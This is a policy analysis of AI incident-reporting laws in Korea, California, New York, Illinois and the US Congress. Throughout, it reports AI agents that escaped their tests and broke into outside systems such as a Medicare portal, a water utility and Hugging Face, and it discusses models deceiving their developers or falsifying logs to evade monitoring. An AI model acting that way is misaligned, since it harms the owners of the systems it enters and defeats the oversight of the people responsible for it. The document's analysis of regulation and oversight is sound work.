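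BSA objects that the draft's definition of an incident could include something as minor as an inaccurate answer, since the Korean constitution protects a wide range of fundamental rights. It wants the trigger to be death, serious injury or major property damage. It also says the draft leaves unclear whether the 24 hours start when a company suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has occurred or confirms it, and asks the ministry to choose confirmation. The complaint about clarity is fair, but confirmation would be a poor choice because the company controls how fast it investigates. BSA also calls 24 hours too short, but Korean online services already have to meet that limit for intrusions, and companies would only have to report at first that something had happened.

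Another objection concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and a customer adds 1.5 × 10^25 more. If the modified model met the other two conditions, the customer would have all the duties in Article 32, even for risks from the original training, which it never saw, and the developer would have none. BSA wants to limit the customer's duties to risks the modification creates. That seems sensible, although few customers can afford so much extra training.

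BSA mainly asked the ministry to wait. The ministry had set up a study group on reforming the Act in March 2026, with members from universities, industry and civil society, and BSA expected the group to review the compute threshold and who should bear the duties. Less than two months after BSA's comments, the chief strategy officer of OpenAI, a BSA member, told the Australian parliament that the company supported mandatory reporting, although an association's comments don't necessarily reflect every member's view.

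The ministry has apparently not published a final notice. 박 (2026) reported on 9 December, in *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥…에이전트는 현재 법제로*, that the study group had drafted a reform to tidy up the Act's terms and keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum.

### The financial-sector guidelines

Korea's AI guidelines for the financial sector, also from 2026, have a broader reporting trigger than the draft notice. They call for firms to report even an incident that may occur, which would include many near misses. But the guidelines are voluntary and set no deadline or penalty.

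The guidelines may still have some effect, since banks have reason to cooperate with their supervisors. Separate binding rules already require financial firms to report hacking and serious system failures, so the guidelines are most useful for less serious problems, such as a lending model that starts to behave oddly before anyone loses money. They do not apply to the company that developed the model.

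### Objections from industry

Companies complain mostly about vague terms. CCIA (2025), an association of technology companies, asked for more precise definitions and a better process for deciding which systems are high-impact. ITIF, an American think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, praises the Act's industrial policy in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). But it says the definitions cover ordinary tools, compute thresholds are crude, and the Act burdens companies with paperwork when it should measure how systems perform.

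For start-ups, finding out whether the law applies may be a bigger problem than the duties themselves. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups by the Startup Alliance, an industry group, 98 percent had no working compliance system. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that complaints continued half a year after the law took effect. These companies are far below the threshold of 10^26 operations, so their difficulties are a reason to clarify the high-impact and transparency rules but have little bearing on incident reports from frontier developers.

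The government finalised the decree largely as drafted and promised to manage it flexibly, according to MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The grace period is the main concession. In September 2026 the government said it was making the criteria in the high-impact AI guideline more specific. In 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026), minister Bae Kyung-hoon argues for developing AI responsibly rather than slowing down.

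### Objections from civil society

Civil society groups think the law does too little. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* describes criticism that the government added nothing to the ten high-impact areas although the Act allowed it to, left out AI used for surveillance, and delayed the penalties. Critics also consider a maximum fine of 30 million won too low to deter a large company.

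They also worry about the people whom AI systems affect. Under the Act's basic principles, these people should be able to get a meaningful explanation of an AI system's result where that is technically and reasonably possible, but the Act gives them no procedure for contesting the result or claiming compensation. A patient harmed by a hospital's diagnostic program would have to rely on ordinary liability law, and the hospital, as a mere user, would have had no duties under the Act. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports similar criticism from November that it is unclear who bears which duty, and that there are too few procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acting by itself causes an accident.

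The government's promise of flexibility addresses industry's concerns much better than it addresses these critics' concerns. A clearer guideline might help a patient indirectly by showing which companies have duties, but only the National Assembly can raise the fines or create a right to compensation.

Members of the Assembly introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, summarised in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies define in advance what an AI agent is allowed to do, and manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems. These bills were still at an early stage in early August. The amendments that have got further mostly promote AI. Since July, public bodies have had to give AI products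 priority consideration when they buy. *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026) reported in October that an amendment on sharing training data from government projects had passed.

If Korea adopts a statutory duty to report AI incidents, it will probably do so by amending the Framework Act. On 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should revise the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence and national security, where the government plans separate legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

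## California, New York and Illinois: state laws for frontier developers

Three American states have passed AI safety statutes, but Congress has not. California's has been in force since 1 January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

These state laws belong in a comparison of national ones partly because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a California statute binds most of the American companies that train frontier models. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center also expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with the GDPR, because running a separate system for each market is expensive. Members of Congress also copy the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the frontier provisions of a bipartisan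 federal draft closely track the state laws, which the draft would displace for three years.

OpenAI has encouraged states to pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, calls this "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Lehane also warns states not to add much to the shared core and would leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI has an obvious interest in uniform rules because they are cheaper to follow.

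### Whom California's law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers any developer that has trained or started to train a frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is one whose training uses more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model.

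Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller frontier developer must publish some basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it.

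SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks and leaves problems such as biased hiring software to other laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
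- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

### The duty to publish a safety framework and follow it

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, whether it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it responds to critical safety incidents. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

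The law does not specify what the framework should say on any of these subjects. According to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. But once the company has made a commitment, breaking it violates state law.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

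SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that a company has not released. The developer's framework has to cover the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law does not define "internal use", so a company could argue that an agent still in training, like the one that entered the Medicare portal, is not yet in use.

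### What counts as a critical safety incident

The law has four categories of critical safety incident, and a developer has to report an event only if it fits one of them.

| What happened | Must someone be hurt? |
|---|---|
| Someone accessed, altered or took the weights of a frontier model without permission | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialised | There must be harm, but it can be to property alone |
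| The developer or user lost control of a frontier model | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| A model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights, however capable the model, until the theft led to an injury. Losing control of a model is not reportable by itself either. Larkfield's agent exceeded its limits and entered a water utility, but nobody was hurt, so the company would have to report the incident only if the agent had also deceived its engineers.

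The second category is harder to interpret. A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, so the category probably covers only events of that size. A cyberattack by an unsupervised agent that destroyed $2 billion of equipment would qualify even if it injured no one. A fall in share prices would not count towards the billion dollars, because the law excludes losses in the value of equity.

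Deception is the only category that does not require harm. It might cover a model that falsified its logs to hide its actions from engineers. But deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The developer judges the risk first, so the state may never learn of an event that the developer decides falls below this threshold.

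### Two deadlines

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. If it discovered on 3 March that a model had falsified its logs in this way, the report would be due by 18 March.

The period shrinks to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. However, the loss-of-control category covers an incident only once someone has been injured. If an agent escaped its developer's control and started opening valves at a chemical plant, the 24-hour rule, read literally, would not apply under that category until someone was hurt. Any sensible developer would call the police anyway, and other laws might require it, but SB 53 would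 do little to speed up the call while it could still prevent injuries.

### Confidentiality, whistleblowers and penalties

Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Incident reports from developers are exempt from California's public records law. The office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the victim. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary without company names.

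Employees are another possible source of information. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

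A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed this definition. An engineer who maintains training servers and sees an agent breaking into another company's network may fall outside it. Older California law still protects that engineer for reporting a suspected crime or other violation. The gap is mainly in protection for reporting conduct that is dangerous but legal, which may be common in a field with few binding rules.

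The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Since a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, one violation can cost it at most 0.2 percent of that revenue, though a series of violations could cost more.

### New York: a shorter deadline and a weaker final text

New York's legislature passed the original, stricter version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

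The first version would have required developers to report more kinds of incidents. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. Developers would have had to report some events that only gave evidence of an increased risk of such harm, such as a model acting by itself in ways no user had requested, or someone stealing its weights. A break-in by an agent could have qualified without injuring anyone, if it was serious enough to count as such evidence. The final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, as Sidhu and colleagues note, so it leaves out most of these early warnings.

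The amendment also reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original figures as $10 million and $30 million. The first version would also have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the closest any of the three states came to a legal standard for the model itself. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendment defined large developers by revenue instead of computing, which reduced the number of companies with the additional duties.

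New York's law remains stricter than California's in its reporting period, which is 72 hours rather than 15 days. The practical difference depends on when each period starts. According to Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours run from the developer's "determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", while California's 15 days run from discovery. On the memo's reading, a company that spent three weeks deciding whether a model's deception had materially increased catastrophic risk could still meet New York's deadline, but California could argue that its 15 days had already passed.

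New York will also have a more specialised regulator. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The department already requires banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so it has experience with short deadlines. Large developers will have to keep ownership and business information on file with the state.

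The act does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. For example, a New York hospital that buys access to a frontier model has no duties under the act.

### Illinois: independent audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York. Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline and maximum penalties as New York.

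The Illinois act's main addition is an annual audit, in which an independent third party hired by a large developer checks whether the developer has complied with the act. No other American state requires this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit matters because developers write their own frameworks. If a developer has promised to review its agents' logs every week, an auditor can ask for twelve months of reviews and count them. California's attorney general would normally need a leak or an incident to know to ask for them.

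Illinois will not require audits for another year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the start date as 1 January 2028. The duty to publish a framework also takes effect then, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Enacted, not yet in force | Enacted, not yet in force |
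| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |
| Usual period for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The industry association CCIA opposed a proposal by some New York legislators to require audits. It argued that audits would create inflexible costs without increasing safety, and pointed out that the EU's code of practice lets some companies assess themselves. The cost argument is weak for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The doubt about safety is more serious. AI auditing has few settled methods, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that Illinois did not create a system for licensing auditors. The developer also chooses and pays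 its auditor, so an auditor that wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has long had the same problem and has not fully solved it.

In 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that start to provide some of what Illinois left out. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Neither bill requires every large developer to undergo an audit.

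### The first year of SB 53

The clearest result so far is that companies have published frameworks. Most of the leading developers already had one, so the main change for them was that a voluntary promise became enforceable. The legislature acknowledged these existing frameworks in SB 53, but found that the developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient. Anthropic published a separate document for the California law in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect.

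Much less is known about incidents. California has not published a count of the reports it has received. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a list of reports owed to the legislature, shows the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. That summary could contain few or no incidents, which would be consistent with a safe year, with companies failing to report, or with a definition of an incident that excludes most of what went wrong.

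The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 suggests that the definition is at least part of the explanation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, might not have changed that. Nobody is known to have been injured, so even for a model above the compute threshold, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion only if the model had also deceived the company or the damage had been enormous.

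State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. That might have covered the intrusion, though OpenAI could have disputed that the risk had increased. In August 2026, OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

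In the best-known alleged violation of SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording on this was ambiguous. A regulator pursuing the case would therefore first have to establish what the framework required.

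California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 15 November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the main claims as deceptive safety statements and public nuisance, an old legal doctrine that states have also used against tobacco and opioid companies.

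Neither claim depends on SB 53, and California could have brought both before the law existed. The suit is at an early stage and the allegations are unproven. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known so far. If the suit succeeds, California will have held a developer responsible for the intrusion more through general law than through SB 53, although statements that OpenAI published to comply with SB 53 might be useful evidence.

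### The case for regulating through transparency

All three states require companies to explain how they address catastrophic risk but set few rules for doing so. John Bailey, who compares the laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. If a 2023 law had prescribed detailed tests for chatbots, it would have been of little use for agents that work for a day without supervision. Companies would still have had to run the old tests, and might have treated passing them as proof of safety.

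A related argument is that legislators don't yet know enough to write good rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma, because acting early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to reduce the dilemma by producing evidence. Developers, which have most of the expertise, choose their methods and disclose the results, and the state checks their claims. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes much the same case for building an evidence base before regulating further. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises the law for leaving room for experiments and basing rules on demonstrated risks.

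Publication can also improve a company's behaviour without any action by the state. Researchers can compare frameworks and point out that one laboratory tests for something another ignores, and customers and insurers can ask why. A company that wants to drop a costly safeguard has to publish and justify the change.

### The reply that companies set their own rules

Suppose one developer promises to test its agents only on networks cut off from the internet, and a second promises to use "appropriate precautions". Both then connect an agent to the internet, and both agents break into a hospital. The first developer has violated SB 53 and can face a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second has probably complied with its framework. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely, and the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much room an ambiguous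 sentence can leave for interpretation.

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation focuses on verification, arguing that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits partly address this gap because they can establish whether a company kept its promises, but an auditor who only checks compliance cannot fault it for promising too little.

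Politics shaped this design, as did uncertainty about the technology. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of American and foreign measures by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This suggests that legislators settled for what they could pass. The modest laws still have some use, because they bind companies that lag behind and stop the leading ones from abandoning their practices without explanation.

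The argument about fast-changing technology is persuasive for evaluation methods but much less so for basic precautions. It would have been sensible in 2023, and still is, to keep test agents off the open internet, preserve their logs and tell a computer's owner when an agent has broken into it. A legislature could require these precautions without predicting how the next model will work.

The events of 2026 also weaken the claim that SB 53 gives legislators the evidence they need. No public record shows that a report under SB 53 revealed the Hugging Face or Medicare intrusion. But the problem is mostly the law's definition of an incident, which a legislature could change while keeping the rest of the transparency model. A duty to report any unauthorised entry by a model into an outside system would be fairly easy to apply, and would have produced the kind of evidence the law was meant to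 collect.

Newsom's administration has since moved towards the critics. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a release of 18 November, recommends that the state, and no longer the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. It also proposes:

- mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment;
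- wider incident reporting;
- tested procedures for shutting a model down, with a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input.

Most of these recommendations would need new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to adopt them. CSIS describes a record of failed bills that might justify scepticism, but its analysis ends in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion.

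## The FRONTIER Act and rival drafts in the US Congress

Congress could prevent California from adopting Newsom's recommendations, because a federal law can displace state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Since then, members of both parties have written drafts that would impose federal safety duties and pre-empt state law to varying degrees. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of them.

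The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), short for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), lists no action since the bill's referral to two House committees that day. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

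### From discussion draft to bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan circulated this discussion draft, dated 2 June, for comment without formally introducing it. It also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and notice of layoffs caused by AI. Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a reworked version of the part on frontier models.

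| | Great American AI Act (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Discussion draft | Introduced, in committee |
| Smallest developers covered | Revenue above $50 million | No minimum revenue |
| Usual period for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deception by a model | Not reportable as such | Reportable in some cases |
| Regulator | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
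| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Pre-emption | State laws on developing AI models, for three years | Three subjects, with no end date |

The bill is stricter than the draft in most of these respects, but it lacks whistleblower protection. This is odd because the bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially. An engineer could use that channel, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it.

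The sponsors also dropped the regulator's funding. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models. The FRONTIER Act gives the new Under Secretary no budget apart from fees that cover the cost of registering developers.

### Whom the bill covers

The bill uses California's definition of a frontier model, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Whether a company has heavier duties depends on its revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

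| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and register |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

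A company moves to a higher group only if it meets both conditions. A laboratory that spent $8 billion on training but earned only $20 million would stay in the lowest group, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. Such a company is plausible, since investors have given billions to laboratories that sell almost nothing.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is a mistake if algorithms keep improving. If a developer trained a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, an incident involving it would not be reportable under the bill, however serious, and the regulator could not change that without a new law.

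The text also has a clerical error. Several provisions refer to the compute threshold as "subsection (l)" of the definitions, but the definitions are numbered. The drafters evidently meant number twelve, and a technical amendment would fix the error.

### Four incident triggers, three without harm

A frontier developer would have to report any of four kinds of critical safety incident:

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights". Nobody needs to have been hurt.
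- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is roughly what it is in California, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.
- "Loss of control of such model". Again, nobody needs to have been hurt.
- A model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This requires no harm, but it must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

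In California, the theft of model weights or a loss of control is reportable only if it results in injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so it would cover many near misses.

How many would depend on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. Larkfield's agent left its test and spent a night in a water utility's network. Larkfield had arguably lost control, since the agent was doing something nobody wanted and nobody was there to stop it. The company could answer that it switched the agent off as soon as anyone looked. The first reading seems closer to the bill's purpose, but the company would be the first to choose between them, and the bill does not clearly give the regulator power to settle the question by rule.

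It is also unclear whether the reporting requirement covers models still in training. The report form must state whether an incident involved internal use, so the requirement is clearly meant to include unreleased models. But a model becomes a frontier model only once its training has used more than 10^26 operations. If an agent escaped when training had used 6 × 10^25 operations, the developer could argue that it had not lost control of a frontier model.

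### The 72-hour report

The 72 hours start when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield reads logs at 9 a.m. on Monday that plainly show the agent was beyond anyone's control. The report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if the company's lawyers don't decide until Friday that the event qualifies. This is better than starting the period at the company's own "determination", which would let a company delay the deadline by deliberating slowly.

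If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Because an incident can count as loss of control without an injury, this rule, probably unlike California's version, could apply to an agent that has started opening valves at a chemical plant but has not yet hurt anyone.

The developer would have to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, and state whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary could require more information by regulation. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports too, but no one would have to notify the water utility. From 2028, Congress and the president would get an annual summary without company names.

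The bill also gives the Under Secretary few investigative powers, and none to demand documents after an incident. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of very large developers by a licensed organisation, but for smaller ones would mostly depend on what the company chose to report.

### How a 2022 cyber law stalled

Congress has set a 72-hour reporting deadline before. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, passed in March 2022, requires companies in sectors such as energy and banking to report a "covered cyber incident" to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. They must also report ransom payments to CISA within 24 hours.

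Congress required the incident to be "substantial" and set a few minimum criteria, but left CISA to complete the definition and decide which companies to cover. The duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency published a proposed rule in April 2024. Its definition included any substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, disruptions of business, and unauthorised access through a supplier such as a cloud company. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations.

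Companies objected that this was far too broad and overlapped with reports they already owed other regulators, and some of the legislators behind the Act agreed. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline, moved its target to May 2026, and in February 2026 announced another round of public meetings about the rule. As of early December 2026, more than four years after Congress created the duty, it does not appear to be in force. Besides the dispute over the definition, staff cuts and government shutdowns probably contributed to the delay.

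The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem by putting its four triggers in the statute. Companies could still argue about "loss of control", but the duty could begin before they settled the argument. But developers must send their reports through a mechanism that the Under Secretary is supposed to set up within 180 days. If the Under Secretary is late, developers will have nowhere to send them. A clause naming a temporary email address would prevent that.

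The 2022 Act also protects companies that report, for example by limiting how regulators can use the reports against them. The FRONTIER Act restricts access to incident reports but has no comparable rule, so a developer's lawyers might advise it to write as little as possible in its reports.

### Two kinds of outside review

Large developers must undergo an annual audit similar to the one in Illinois. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result.

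For very large developers, the bill adds a review of whether the framework is good enough. A licensed "independent verification organization" would assess the company at least every six months, with access to its records, staff and systems. The verifier could object that the company had promised too little, which an Illinois auditor cannot do. If it found a weakness, the company would have fourteen days to reply with a plan, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on the plan. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

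The test the verifier must apply is less convincing. Risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes easily. Many people would still consider that risk unacceptable, especially those who would suffer the disaster without sharing much in the benefits. Nobody can estimate these probabilities with much confidence either.

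Developers would choose and pay their verifiers. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or approved models that turned out to be unsafe, which should make lenient verifiers more careful. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which removes another reason to be careful. That protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt a small auditing firm.

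### Penalties and emergency orders

A developer that broke the transparency, audit or reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, so reporting an incident thirty days late could cost up to $30 million. Unlike California's penalties, these would also apply to the smallest frontier developers. The federal attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had asked to receive the reports.

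Section 8 goes much further and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, and the government would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Anyone who violated an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to ten years in prison.

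The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a risk can qualify even if the disaster itself isn't near. For example, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might pose a present risk for years. A Secretary could use this wording to restrict a model well before an emergency, though a court might interpret it more narrowly.

Companies have reason to worry about the procedure. They could not challenge a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary had issued a final one, and a six-week suspension is expensive for a company whose competitors release a model every month. But Section 8 would also protect developers from improvised orders with no hearing, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic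 risk.

### What the rival proposals would do differently

A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give companies seven days to report an incident. Companies can find out roughly what happened in a week, so their reports might be more accurate than those due in 72 hours. But if an AI agent has copied a utility's passwords, someone could use them during the extra four days. The EU's code of practice requires a short first report with later updates, which provides most of the benefits of both early warning and accuracy.

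In the Senate, Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, has been negotiating an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Its main idea is a duty of care, which would legally require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking such steps. They also wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, and their draft would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

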